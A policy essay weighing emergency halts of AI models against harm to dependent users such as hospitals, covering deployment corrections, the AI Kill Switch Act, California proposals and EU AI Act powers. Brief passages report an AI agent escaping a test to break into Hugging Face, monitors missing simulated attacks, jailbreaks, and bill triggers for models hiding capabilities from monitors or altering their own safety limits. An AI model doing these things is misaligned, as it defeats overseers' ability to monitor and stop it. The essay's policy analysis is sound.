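The December estimate is a less obvious reason to have acted sooner than it seems, because it described a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fifteen crashes in 30 years among that many aircraft is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. Between December and July, 387 aircraft would complete about 226 aircraft-years. If the risk per aircraft was constant, the FAA's figures implied roughly a 2% chance of another crash before the fix, and about five deaths on average. An official could have thought that risk tolerable for seven months.

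The FAA's earlier risk estimate was probably much too low. After the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new estimate, which an official said suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days if nothing changed. Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that managers never reviewed the draft because it lacked detailed flight data. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the FAA's method produced precise numbers from partly subjective judgments. The judgment about pilots was particularly optimistic. This supports the halt-first view, since a low risk estimate is a weak reason to keep a service running if it depends on a guess that nobody has checked.

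Waiting only delayed the grounding, which lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Boeing's fix took until late 2020, well past the July 2019 date that had made waiting look reasonable. Grounding the fleet in December 2018 would also have been very expensive, but the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would probably have lived.

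However, airlines' dependence on the aircraft does not seem to be why the FAA waited. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that individual engineers recommended grounding after the second crash, while senior officials wanted better data first. The Associated Press describes this as overruling the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes it more mildly, as a delay to obtain and interpret data. On either account, the case strongly supports halting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show how much users' reliance should count.

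AI also differs from aircraft in ways that weaken the comparison. By December 2018, the FAA knew of 189 deaths and the mechanism involved, whereas the developer in the hospital example has a credible message from a researcher and no victims. The FAA could also estimate risk, however badly, from flights and pilots' reactions, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a jailbreak leads to a serious attack.

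The harm from stopping also differs. Airlines could move many passengers to other aircraft, and those who couldn't travel were usually safe at home, but emergency patients keep arriving after the triage tool stops. Grounding the 737 MAX also protected the passengers whose journeys it disrupted, while halting the hospital's model would put patients at some risk mainly to protect other people.

### When a halt does harm

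The main objection to halting first is that a halt can itself cause deaths. Without the model, the hospital group's triage nurses would have little time to spare, and a patient with a serious infection might wait too long for treatment and die. That death would be as irreversible as any harm an attacker could cause. When lives are at risk either way, the argument from irreversible harm therefore applies to both choices, and the decision depends on how likely and how large each harm is.

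False alarms make this worse. Suppose a developer receives ten credible warnings a year and only one is a real danger. If it halts the model for 48 hours each time, hospitals lose their tool for 20 days a year, 18 of them unnecessarily. Customers would press for exemptions, and staff who had caused several needless halts might hesitate when a danger was real.

The June shutdown may have had some of this effect, given how many security leaders opposed it, but there have been too few such halts to measure whether they make officials more reluctant. Better detection would help, but current monitoring misses a great deal. When Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, they caught only eight every time and missed 20 every time, according to Axios. Making the monitors more sensitive would probably catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

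Supporters of halting first can reply that users' reliance should be reduced beforehand instead of weighed during the emergency. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes of the government's powers, and the same is true of hospital staffing. If the group still had two triage nurses in each department, they would be busy 47% of the time without the model, the same share as one nurse with it. But employing two every evening would cancel the saving from the tool. Nurses on call would cost less but take time to arrive. Practising with the paper form every few months would cost little.

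Such preparation would make a halt safer for patients and weaken the developer's incentive to become indispensable. But a hospital can't easily prepare to lose a model if it doesn't know its vendor uses one. A hospital that pays for spare nurses also has higher costs than a neighbour that assumes it will never need them. Some hospitals will probably prepare only if a regulator or a contract requires it.

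Someone who holds the halt-first view would stop the model at 5 pm even though the group in the example hasn't prepared, because if the halt waited until every hospital was ready, the least prepared hospital would determine when a dangerous model stops. Halting then is hard on the 42 patients who arrive each hour, who had no say in how the group staffed its emergency departments.

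## The view that users' reliance should limit halts

People who want to limit halts start from those 42 patients an hour. They argue that losing a service can hurt those who depend on it as surely as misuse can hurt strangers, so whoever stops it needs a reason strong enough to justify that harm. But the loudest objections to the June 2026 shutdown came from computer-security specialists who worried about hackers and said little about hospitals.

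### Taking tools from defenders

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the security leaders' open letter against the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers called it dangerous "to pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason". Attackers and defenders both use AI to search software for flaws, and defenders need to find and repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to follow policy and attackers don't. A bank's security team may need weeks of approvals before it can send code to a new AI supplier, while a criminal can switch within hours.

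In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, gives some idea of what defenders had to lose from a halt. Mozilla's Firefox team used an early version of Mythos to find 271 bugs, which it fixed in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the flaws had patches. Krikorian accepts that the real shortage is of people to sort and repair flaws. With about 1,500 known flaws still unpatched, many projects could have kept fixing flaws through a 19-day halt, although they would have lost the model's help in writing repairs.

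Like Anthropic, the signers said other models could do what had alarmed the government in Fable 5. If so, defenders could have used those models too. Krikorian cites a British government test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and the early version of Mythos did so in three. The claim of serious harm to defenders is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and could search an entire operating-system kernel for hours. Amazon's researchers had not got Fable to do that.

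Stamos, who works for an AI security start-up, thought it lucky that Fable had been on sale only briefly. He expected that company systems would have gone down worldwide if the government had pulled the older Opus 4.8 instead. Most companies, he said, have no automatic way to switch to a backup supplier and have never tested how their software behaves on a weaker model. Stamos is an experienced engineer, but nobody has measured the effect he predicts.

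### What a supplier owes to people it invited to rely on it

The moral argument for limiting halts begins with the developer's own conduct. The developer advertises its model for hospital work and earns money from every request. It can foresee that hospitals will reorganise around the model, because they buy it mainly to save staff time. In the hospital example, the group can't quickly replace the triage nurses it has cut, so if the model stops, patients may be worse off than if the group had never bought the tool. The developer helped create that danger and profited from it, so it should take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

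The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a principle of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose you have intentionally or carelessly led someone to expect that you will do something, and you have good reason to think they will suffer a significant loss if you don't. Scanlon argues that you must then take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, even if you never promised anything. You could do what they expect, warn them in time or compensate them. He thinks you must do what they expect only under stricter conditions, such as when you have knowingly given an assurance that the other person wanted.

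A developer that sells its service "as available" has probably not given that assurance, so it could meet Scanlon's principle by warning hospitals or supplying another model, without keeping the first one running. Compensation is a poor option here because money can't help a patient who has died.

Scanlon's principle fits the hospital better than its patients, who may not know the model exists and so expect nothing from its developer. Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) applies more directly to patients. Goodin argues that we have special responsibilities to people whose interests are vulnerable to our choices, whether or not we agreed to look after them, and that these responsibilities grow stronger the more our choices affect them. On this account, a government that orders a halt has duties to emergency patients even though it never invited any hospital to use the model.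 The hospital also has duties to these patients, probably stronger ones, because it decides how many nurses are working.

The strength of the moral argument depends on how one judges whether a user is "worse off". Suppose a triage nurse costs the hospital group $60 an hour. Using one fewer nurse for seven hours each evening in each of six departments saves $2,520 an evening, or about $920,000 a year before the price of the tool. Bringing those nurses back at double pay for the two evenings of a 48-hour halt would cost about $10,000, so over several years the group could easily save money despite the halt. But a patient who deteriorates in Friday's queue is worse off, because without the tool there would have been a second nurse. The argument therefore supports protecting patients' health much more strongly than protecting the hospital's budget.

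American law recognises a narrower version of the duty, called promissory estoppel. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (American Law Institute, 1981), a promise can bind someone without a contract if they should reasonably expect another person to act because of it, that person does act, and only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice. The rule can also protect a third party who relies on the promise, so it might help a hospital that has no agreement with the developer. Courts can limit the remedy, for example to what the person spent because they relied on the promise.

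But dependence alone does not legally oblige a company to keep operating. In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers v. United States Steel* (1980), steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to stop the company from closing two mills, arguing that managers had told them the mills would stay open if they became profitable. A federal appeals court found no definite promise and accepted the company's figures showing that the mills were not profitable. It also rejected the argument that the community's long dependence on the mills gave it a property right in them. A hospital that sued an AI developer after relying on its advertising would probably lose for similar reasons, especially if the developer's terms reserve the right to suspend the service.

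### When there is no substitute

The argument from reliance is strongest when users can't go back. Second Sight, a California company, sold a retinal implant called the Argus II to people who had lost their sight to an inherited disease. A camera in the user's glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which passed signals to electrodes in the eye. The device cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and gave users a rough sense of light and shapes. More than 350 people had the implant.

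Second Sight stopped making the Argus II implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly ran out of money. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum article by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, describes what happened to users. Ross Doerr learned of the layoffs from a therapist who had worked with the company. When he later needed a brain scan, the company could not be reached for advice on whether an MRI was safe with the implant. Jeroen Perk broke his processor and had to find a spare through other contacts because the company no longer repaired processors.

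No other company could take over, because the implants worked only with Second Sight's equipment. Some users were arguably worse off than if they had never had the surgery, because they had to trace the implant's manufacturer before they could have an MRI. Second Sight didn't have the money to support the implants indefinitely, but it could have told users promptly, published the MRI guidance and released repair instructions at fairly little cost. The hospital group in the example is better off than Second Sight's users, because its staff could return to paper within minutes, even if the first evening went badly.

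### An off switch as a new danger

Other critics object to a legal requirement that AI systems have a means of being stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Representative Ted Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the new session begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argue that the switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure without solving the problem that worries its supporters. They favor rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures.

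CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that as power grids, water systems and banks adopt AI agents, a required off switch becomes a weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government listen in. The flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994 mainly let users avoid the government's access while keeping the encryption, although the article says it let unauthorised people exploit that access. The better lesson from Clipper is that a control required by law may not work when officials need it.

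Attacks on industrial shutdown systems are more relevant evidence. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that refineries and chemical plants already make wide use of emergency shutdown systems. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to break into one such system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security firm FireEye reported that they triggered a shutdown, probably by accident, while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Someone who controls a safety system can stop a plant needlessly or prevent it from stopping in an emergency. Refineries keep these systems anyway because running without them would be more dangerous.

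For hosted AI models, much of this risk already exists. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 without any special device, and an attacker who took over a developer's internal controls could do the same. How much risk the bill would add depends on how the halt mechanism is designed. If an official could stop a model remotely, an attacker with one stolen password might be able to cut off the triage tool for all 41 hospital groups in the example. Requiring the official to contact the developer's staff, who would then check the order, would make an attack harder but a genuine halt slower.

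A government could also misuse the power without any hacking. Stamos suggested that officials issued the June order either because they overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or because they were punishing a company they disliked. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before using the new power. This consultation might catch a technical mistake, but it offers little protection against a political decision because all three officials answer to the same president.

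In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who may use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Krikorian asks for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the order and independent checks. He also notes that a White House national security memo says no company should be able to disable an AI system that "warfighters depend on" without the government's approval. In the memo, as in the Pentagon's six-month phase-out, the government's own reliance is a reason to limit a halt.

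South Korea's 2026 AI law offers a partial model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares halt powers across countries, describes a provision of the Korean law that lets the authorities order an AI business to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties. A company that knows which duty it has broken has some idea of how to restore its service, which Anthropic lacked in June. But such a rule may not cover unforeseen dangers, which are often the reason for a precautionary halt. Requiring officials to give written reasons within a day, even if some stay secret, would still allow halts over unforeseen dangers while giving the developer something to respond to.

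### Warnings, fallbacks and strangers

Developers can reply that they warned their customers, and a warning does reduce what they owe because it gives a hospital the chance to prepare. But a contract clause that says the service may stop, without saying how likely or sudden a halt might be, gives a hospital little to plan with. It is even less useful when the same company advertises the model for clinical work. The June shutdown was a much clearer warning, and a hospital that has cut staff since then can't easily claim that a sudden halt was unthinkable. That warning shifts responsibility from the developer towards the hospital, but the hospital's patients, who haven't agreed to anything, still have a claim to protection.

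The same reasoning applies to a hospital that ignored a cheap fallback. Scanlon's principle requires reasonable steps, and it would be unreasonable to make a developer prevent every loss that its customer could have avoided for a few thousand dollars. The hospital could have practised with the paper form or tested a second model for that much, but not kept a second triage nurse in each department, which costs $920,000 a year. A hospital that skipped the cheap precautions has a weak claim to recover its overtime costs. But on Friday evening the developer can't tell which hospitals prepared, and patients shouldn't suffer for their managers' mistakes. It makes more sense to protect the patients first and deal with the hospital's failure later.

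This view is hardest to defend when the danger falls on outsiders, as in the hospital example. The hospital can't accept the risk of a network attack on behalf of strangers. Those strangers are also vulnerable to the developer's choice, so Goodin's principle protects them as well as the patients. Relying on a service can't give anyone a right to have others endangered, just as a town's dependence on a factory's jobs doesn't entitle the factory to poison the next town's water.

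A developer that encouraged a hospital to depend on its model and then withdraws it is doing more than declining to help. It is closer to someone who offers to hold a ladder and walks away while the other person is at the top. This weakens an argument some philosophers would add, that causing harm is worse than failing to help, which seems to favour stopping the model. The developer may still have to stop the model to prevent urgent harm to others, but it should at least warn the hospital as it does so.

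If the danger to strangers is serious and a halt would reduce it, users' reliance can't justify keeping the dangerous capability available. The developer still owes hospitals prompt notice and, if it has a safe one, a substitute model. Reliance has more weight when attackers could switch to another model, because a halt would then harm patients just as much while giving strangers little protection. The developer in the example should therefore spend part of Friday evening trying the researcher's method on its competitors' models.

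## The view that halts should be graduated and planned in advance

A third group argues that a developer's duty to its users is mainly a duty to prepare, because by 5 pm on Friday most of the options that would help the hospital are gone. The developer can't find out which requests come from emergency departments, the hospital hasn't practised its fallback, and nobody has agreed who should call whom. On this view, the developer should be able to restrict a model in steps, should settle in advance what critical users will fall back on, and should state in its contracts that it may still shut the model down. Some of these ideas have since appeared in bills, usually in a weaker form.

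### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early and detailed account of this approach. They noticed that researchers had published much about testing models before release but very little about what to do if a dangerous one was released anyway. Their plan, which covers only hosted models, adapts methods that computer-security teams use to handle break-ins.

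A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. The paper sorts these corrections into five kinds, which a developer can combine. The last column of the table applies each kind to the hospital example.

| Kind of correction | Examples | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Blocking suspect accounts; keeping access only for an approved list | Keeps the tool if its vendor is on the list |
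| Limits on frequency | Capping the number of requests an hour | May lose most of the service unless exempt |
| Restrictions on capabilities | Filtering out dangerous answers, such as attack code | Probably keeps all three jobs |
| Restrictions on uses | Banning high-stakes uses; cutting the model off from the web | Loses triage under a high-stakes ban |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model; cutting the power; deleting it | Loses all three jobs |

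A mild restriction can still hurt the wrong people. Each emergency patient in the example generates at least two requests, one for triage and one for the doctor's note, so the hospital group sends 84 an hour. If the vendor's 40 other customers are the same size, the vendor sends 3,444 an hour in total. A cap of 100 requests an hour for each account would let through about 3% of the vendor's requests, while an attacker with 20 accounts could send 2,000 an hour. The developer would therefore have to exempt the vendor for the cap to protect patients.

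O'Brien and colleagues illustrate such an exemption with a hypothetical case. A company raises its hourly usage limit, and attackers use the extra capacity to run AI agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except those already on its approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It emails its other customers, and contacts any safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss moving them to other systems.

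In their other invented case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone at once and helps safety-critical customers first, moving them to a weaker system or to human staff. A graduated halt therefore doesn't have to begin with the mildest step. The hospital example could have the same weakness, because the vendor sends requests for all 41 hospital groups and an attacker who stole its credentials could keep using the model.

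### Four stages of preparation and response

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, beginning with preparation. The developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may give the order, and trains staff to carry it out. It also works with customers in safety-critical fields to decide what they will use if the service stops.

One example of a proposed threshold covers biological weapons. If the developer has demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, it calls an emergency meeting. It then limits the model to approved safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

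In the second stage, monitoring, staff and software watch for signs that a threshold has been crossed and separate real incidents from false alarms. In the third, execution, the developer applies the restriction, alerts the authorities, starts the fallbacks and tells customers. In the fourth, recovery, the developer repairs and tests the model, restores the service and gives customers a remedy.

Under this proposal, software would make some decisions, since a filter has to block instructions for a pathogen before the user reads them. For other decisions, an AI company could let several people trigger a halt, much as Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause the line. Sharing this power would make a halt less likely to wait for one absent executive, but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

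They advise developers to put all this into their contracts. The terms would require a fallback plan for safety-critical uses, and a "deployment correction clause" could protect the developer when it restricts the model. A hospital, for example, would know in advance that the service might stop and would have a plan for it.

Anthropic already disclaims liability for its customers' losses from a suspension, so a company in its position would gain little from that bargain by promising fallbacks. A clause in the developer's contract would also bind only the cloud platform or the vendor unless they wrote the same terms into their own contracts with hospitals, and even then patients would have no say.

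An approved list is also difficult in practice. According to the paper, people who reach a model through someone else's product are harder to identify, and developers may need identity checks and data-sharing to find them. In the hospital example, the vendor could register its triage tool with the cloud platform and the developer before anything went wrong. Some vendors would exaggerate how critical their products were, so someone would have to check their claims.

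O'Brien and colleagues expect shutdowns to become harder as more people rely on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users could depend on either. Shutting down a model embedded in many products could break those products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a fallback is sometimes inappropriate and that it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start, for example in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

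Their framework is a proposal supported by experience in other industries, and they had no results from AI companies to report. The June 2026 shutdown did not test it either, because Anthropic had no reliable way to identify the users the government wanted to exclude.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 is similar to O'Brien and colleagues' plan in one part but differs in another. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells access to others and earns at least $500 million a year from the technology.

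Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain a way to stop their models. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", according to the text from the US House of Representatives. Its steps include throttling a model, disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

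This is the most useful part of the bill for a hospital, but it only requires the Secretary to consider these things. The final rules could require an off switch and leave out the backups. Even a rule that required backups would apply to the developer, which can offer an older model but can't supply another triage nurse.

The steps under consideration would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk", which fits a precautionary halt. The emergency power is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

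- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the developer or operator loses control, for example because the model changes its own safety restrictions without permission.

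The bill requires deaths or damage only for unintended conduct, but it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The evidence in the hospital example comes from a researcher's test, so it probably wouldn't justify an order unless someone had already used the method outside a test. The same goes for the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June. A government that wanted to stop a model on such evidence would have to use another power, as it did then with export controls.

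The sponsors describe the power more broadly. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which would cover a danger that nobody has yet acted on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the break-in at Hugging Face in support of the bill. The bill may not cover even that incident, because OpenAI's agent began in a structured test and then escaped. The Secretary could reasonably argue that everything after the escape happened outside the test, but OpenAI might disagree.

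Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This wording leaves out the harm that the halt itself would do. The Secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders. The Secretary could therefore shut down the model on Friday evening without asking how many emergency departments use it.

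The company would have to tell each operator and user about the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". The bill sets no minimum notice, and the duty begins only once the Secretary has issued the order. A company that breaks the emergency provisions could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the developer in the example could tell only the cloud platform, and couldn't be sure that the message would reach the wards.

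Only the company can challenge an order. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. This process could take a week, and the order stays in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A hospital has no right to ask for an exemption itself, so its interests depend on a developer that may prefer not to dispute the order with the government.

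The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on the reasons for an order, the actions taken and the company involved. The report would not have to cover the effect on users. The bill provides no compensation for anyone who loses the service.

The US House of Representatives recorded the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass it this year because closed models were already breaking into other companies' systems, according to his office. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September, Congress looked unlikely to act on AI's wider dangers before the November elections. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

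### California's three attempts

California's legislature considered the problem of dependent users before Congress did. Its 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking site. They would also have had to explain in a safety plan when they would do so. The bill would also have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

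SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This duty would have applied to the company at the moment of the halt, whereas the federal bill asks officials to consider infrastructure when they write general rules. On Friday evening, the developer would have had to consider what might break, but not to keep anything running or warn anyone. The phrase "as appropriate" also left the developer to judge how much weight to give that risk.

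Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies criticised the bill, partly for requirements they called technically infeasible. Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require an off switch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with laws abroad, finds that, more generally, the strictest American proposals have stalled, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have passed.

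Newsom returned to the subject on 18 September 2026 with California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state AI law. One question for the agency was whether to require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it worked. The order did not stop any model or mention what would happen to users if one were stopped.

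The agency's recommendations go further than the order. Companies would have to develop verified plans to contain their models' risks, including a way to shut the models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which republished a CalMatters story. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

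Making the state a last resort could help users, because the developer would get the first chance to try a smaller step. But the developer might refuse a full shutdown because hospitals depend on its model, and officials would then have to decide whether that was a good reason. The governor's summary doesn't mention fallbacks or notice for users, but the recommendations are not yet a bill, so legislators could add both. They can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority".

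A proposed California ballot initiative would also create a shutdown power. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, it would set up a commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm". That trigger would allow a halt before anyone was hurt, which the federal bill's emergency power often would not allow.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union has gone furthest in putting such powers into law. Its AI Act divides them among hospital staff, the company that supplies the AI system, national authorities and the European Commission. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so its stricter rules would cover the invented hospital's tool if the hospital were in the EU.

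Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button, or something similar, to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Few other shutdown laws regulate the condition in which a halt leaves the system. But Article 14 covers situations like a nurse switching off one hospital's tool, and a developer who stops the underlying model from another continent might leave the tool in quite a different condition.

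Under Article 20, a supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The supplier must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. In the example, the supplier is probably the software vendor, which, unlike the developer, knows which hospitals to call.

Article 79 lets a national authority investigate an AI system that presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. This deadline might incidentally give users some time to prepare, but they have no right to that time.

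None of these three articles fits the Friday emergency well, because the triage tool works properly and the danger comes from what others can do with the model. Article 93 fits better, as it lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding promises instead, which leaves room for smaller steps. Hospitals have no right to take part in that dialogue.

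Articles 79 and 93 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Articles 14 and 20 were due to cover triage systems from the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for uses such as triage until as late as December 2027.

| Law or proposal | Who may halt | Trigger | What users would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security, by ordering the company | A covered incident that has occurred | Notice "to the extent practicable" |
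| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Developer | Conditions in its own safety plan | No direct right; developer considers infrastructure |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency | Nothing in the official summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | Their own judgment | A stop that leaves a safe state |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Supplier of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Information, where applicable |
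| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A risk and a breach of the Act | No right to notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | No right to notice |

### Steps cost time

People who favour an immediate halt object that every intermediate step gives an attacker more time. Suppose the developer spends an hour blocking questions about computer security, another hour finding that the block doesn't hold, and two more setting up an approved list. The attacker has then had four more hours than an immediate halt would have allowed.

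In O'Brien and colleagues' rabies case, the company goes straight to full withdrawal, which partly answers this concern. A developer that has built and tested an approved list beforehand could also switch to it in minutes. But a graduated plan can lead people to expect officials to start with the smallest step. Under a rule of proportionality, an official who orders a full shutdown may have to explain why a smaller step wouldn't have worked, and so may hesitate to order one.

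The choice between steps depends on how likely an attack is and how much of the danger each step removes. In the earlier example, a weekend's halt costs users $100 million and an attack does $10 billion of damage. Suppose limiting service to an approved list of customers costs users only $10 million but leaves a tenth of the danger, because attackers might steal a customer's credentials. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the list costs $60 million on average ($10 million to users and $50 million in remaining risk), against $100 million for the full halt. The two options cost the same at 9%, and at 20% the list costs $210 million, so the full halt is better.

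If the list leaves half of the danger instead of a tenth, the full halt becomes the better choice once the chance of an attack passes 1.8%. A developer that has never tested its list won't know which fraction is closer to the truth, and on a Friday evening it has little time to find out. This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare, and also to shut the model down when nobody has prepared.

### What "proportionate" leaves out

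People who think users' reliance should limit halts object instead that a promise to act proportionately is too vague to protect anyone. The hospital's managers can't plan a rota around it because they would need to know which model will replace the current one, how quickly, and for how long.

The triggers in newer proposals are no clearer. In November 2026, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act that would let the federal government stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for companies' risk managers, objects that this phrase and California's "emergency" call for judgment without indicating what evidence would be enough. Two officials could read the researcher's message at 5 pm and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

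Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every danger in advance. Written thresholds like the one for pathogens would reduce it for the dangers people already expect. Publishing the thresholds in detail could show attackers how to stay just below them, but a developer could share them privately with regulators and critical customers.

Another worry is that the duty to prepare will fall mainly on the hospital. A developer could require every safety-critical customer to have a fallback, collect their signatures and treat its own obligation as met. The hospital group's neglected paper form would already satisfy that requirement.

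Bureau of AI recommends that organisations write down how to switch off each important AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what other work would fail as a result, and then rehearse the procedure. The hospital can run this drill on its own by turning off the triage tool for an hour on a quiet morning with a second nurse standing by. Rehearsing the whole chain would need the developer, the cloud platform and the vendor to take part. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor SB 1047 would require them to rehearse with the hospitals that depend on them.

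## How much harm a sudden loss of service does

Whether hospitals need rehearsals and backup models depends on what happens to patients when a service stops and the hospital has neither. No published study appears to have followed a hospital that suddenly lost access to a language model. The closest evidence comes from failures and attacks that disabled other hospital systems, often many at once.

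### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers running its Falcon software. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) estimated how many American hospitals lost services. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every three hours for signs of cyberattacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the previous two weeks. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of its addresses that responded was far outside the usual range, or if an online connection to its patient records stopped responding.

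By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had a disruption, and 1,098 separate services went down across them. Researchers looked up what each service did and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including tools for viewing records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. More than half had no role in care or research, or the researchers couldn't identify them. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, and 8% took more than two days.

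CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked their findings with the hospitals. A separate failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud also happened at about the same time. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have kept a system running even when it appeared to be down from outside. They also had no data on what happened to patients. Their study is better evidence of how many hospitals one supplier can disrupt in a night than of how much harm the disruption did.

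### Deaths during ransomware attacks

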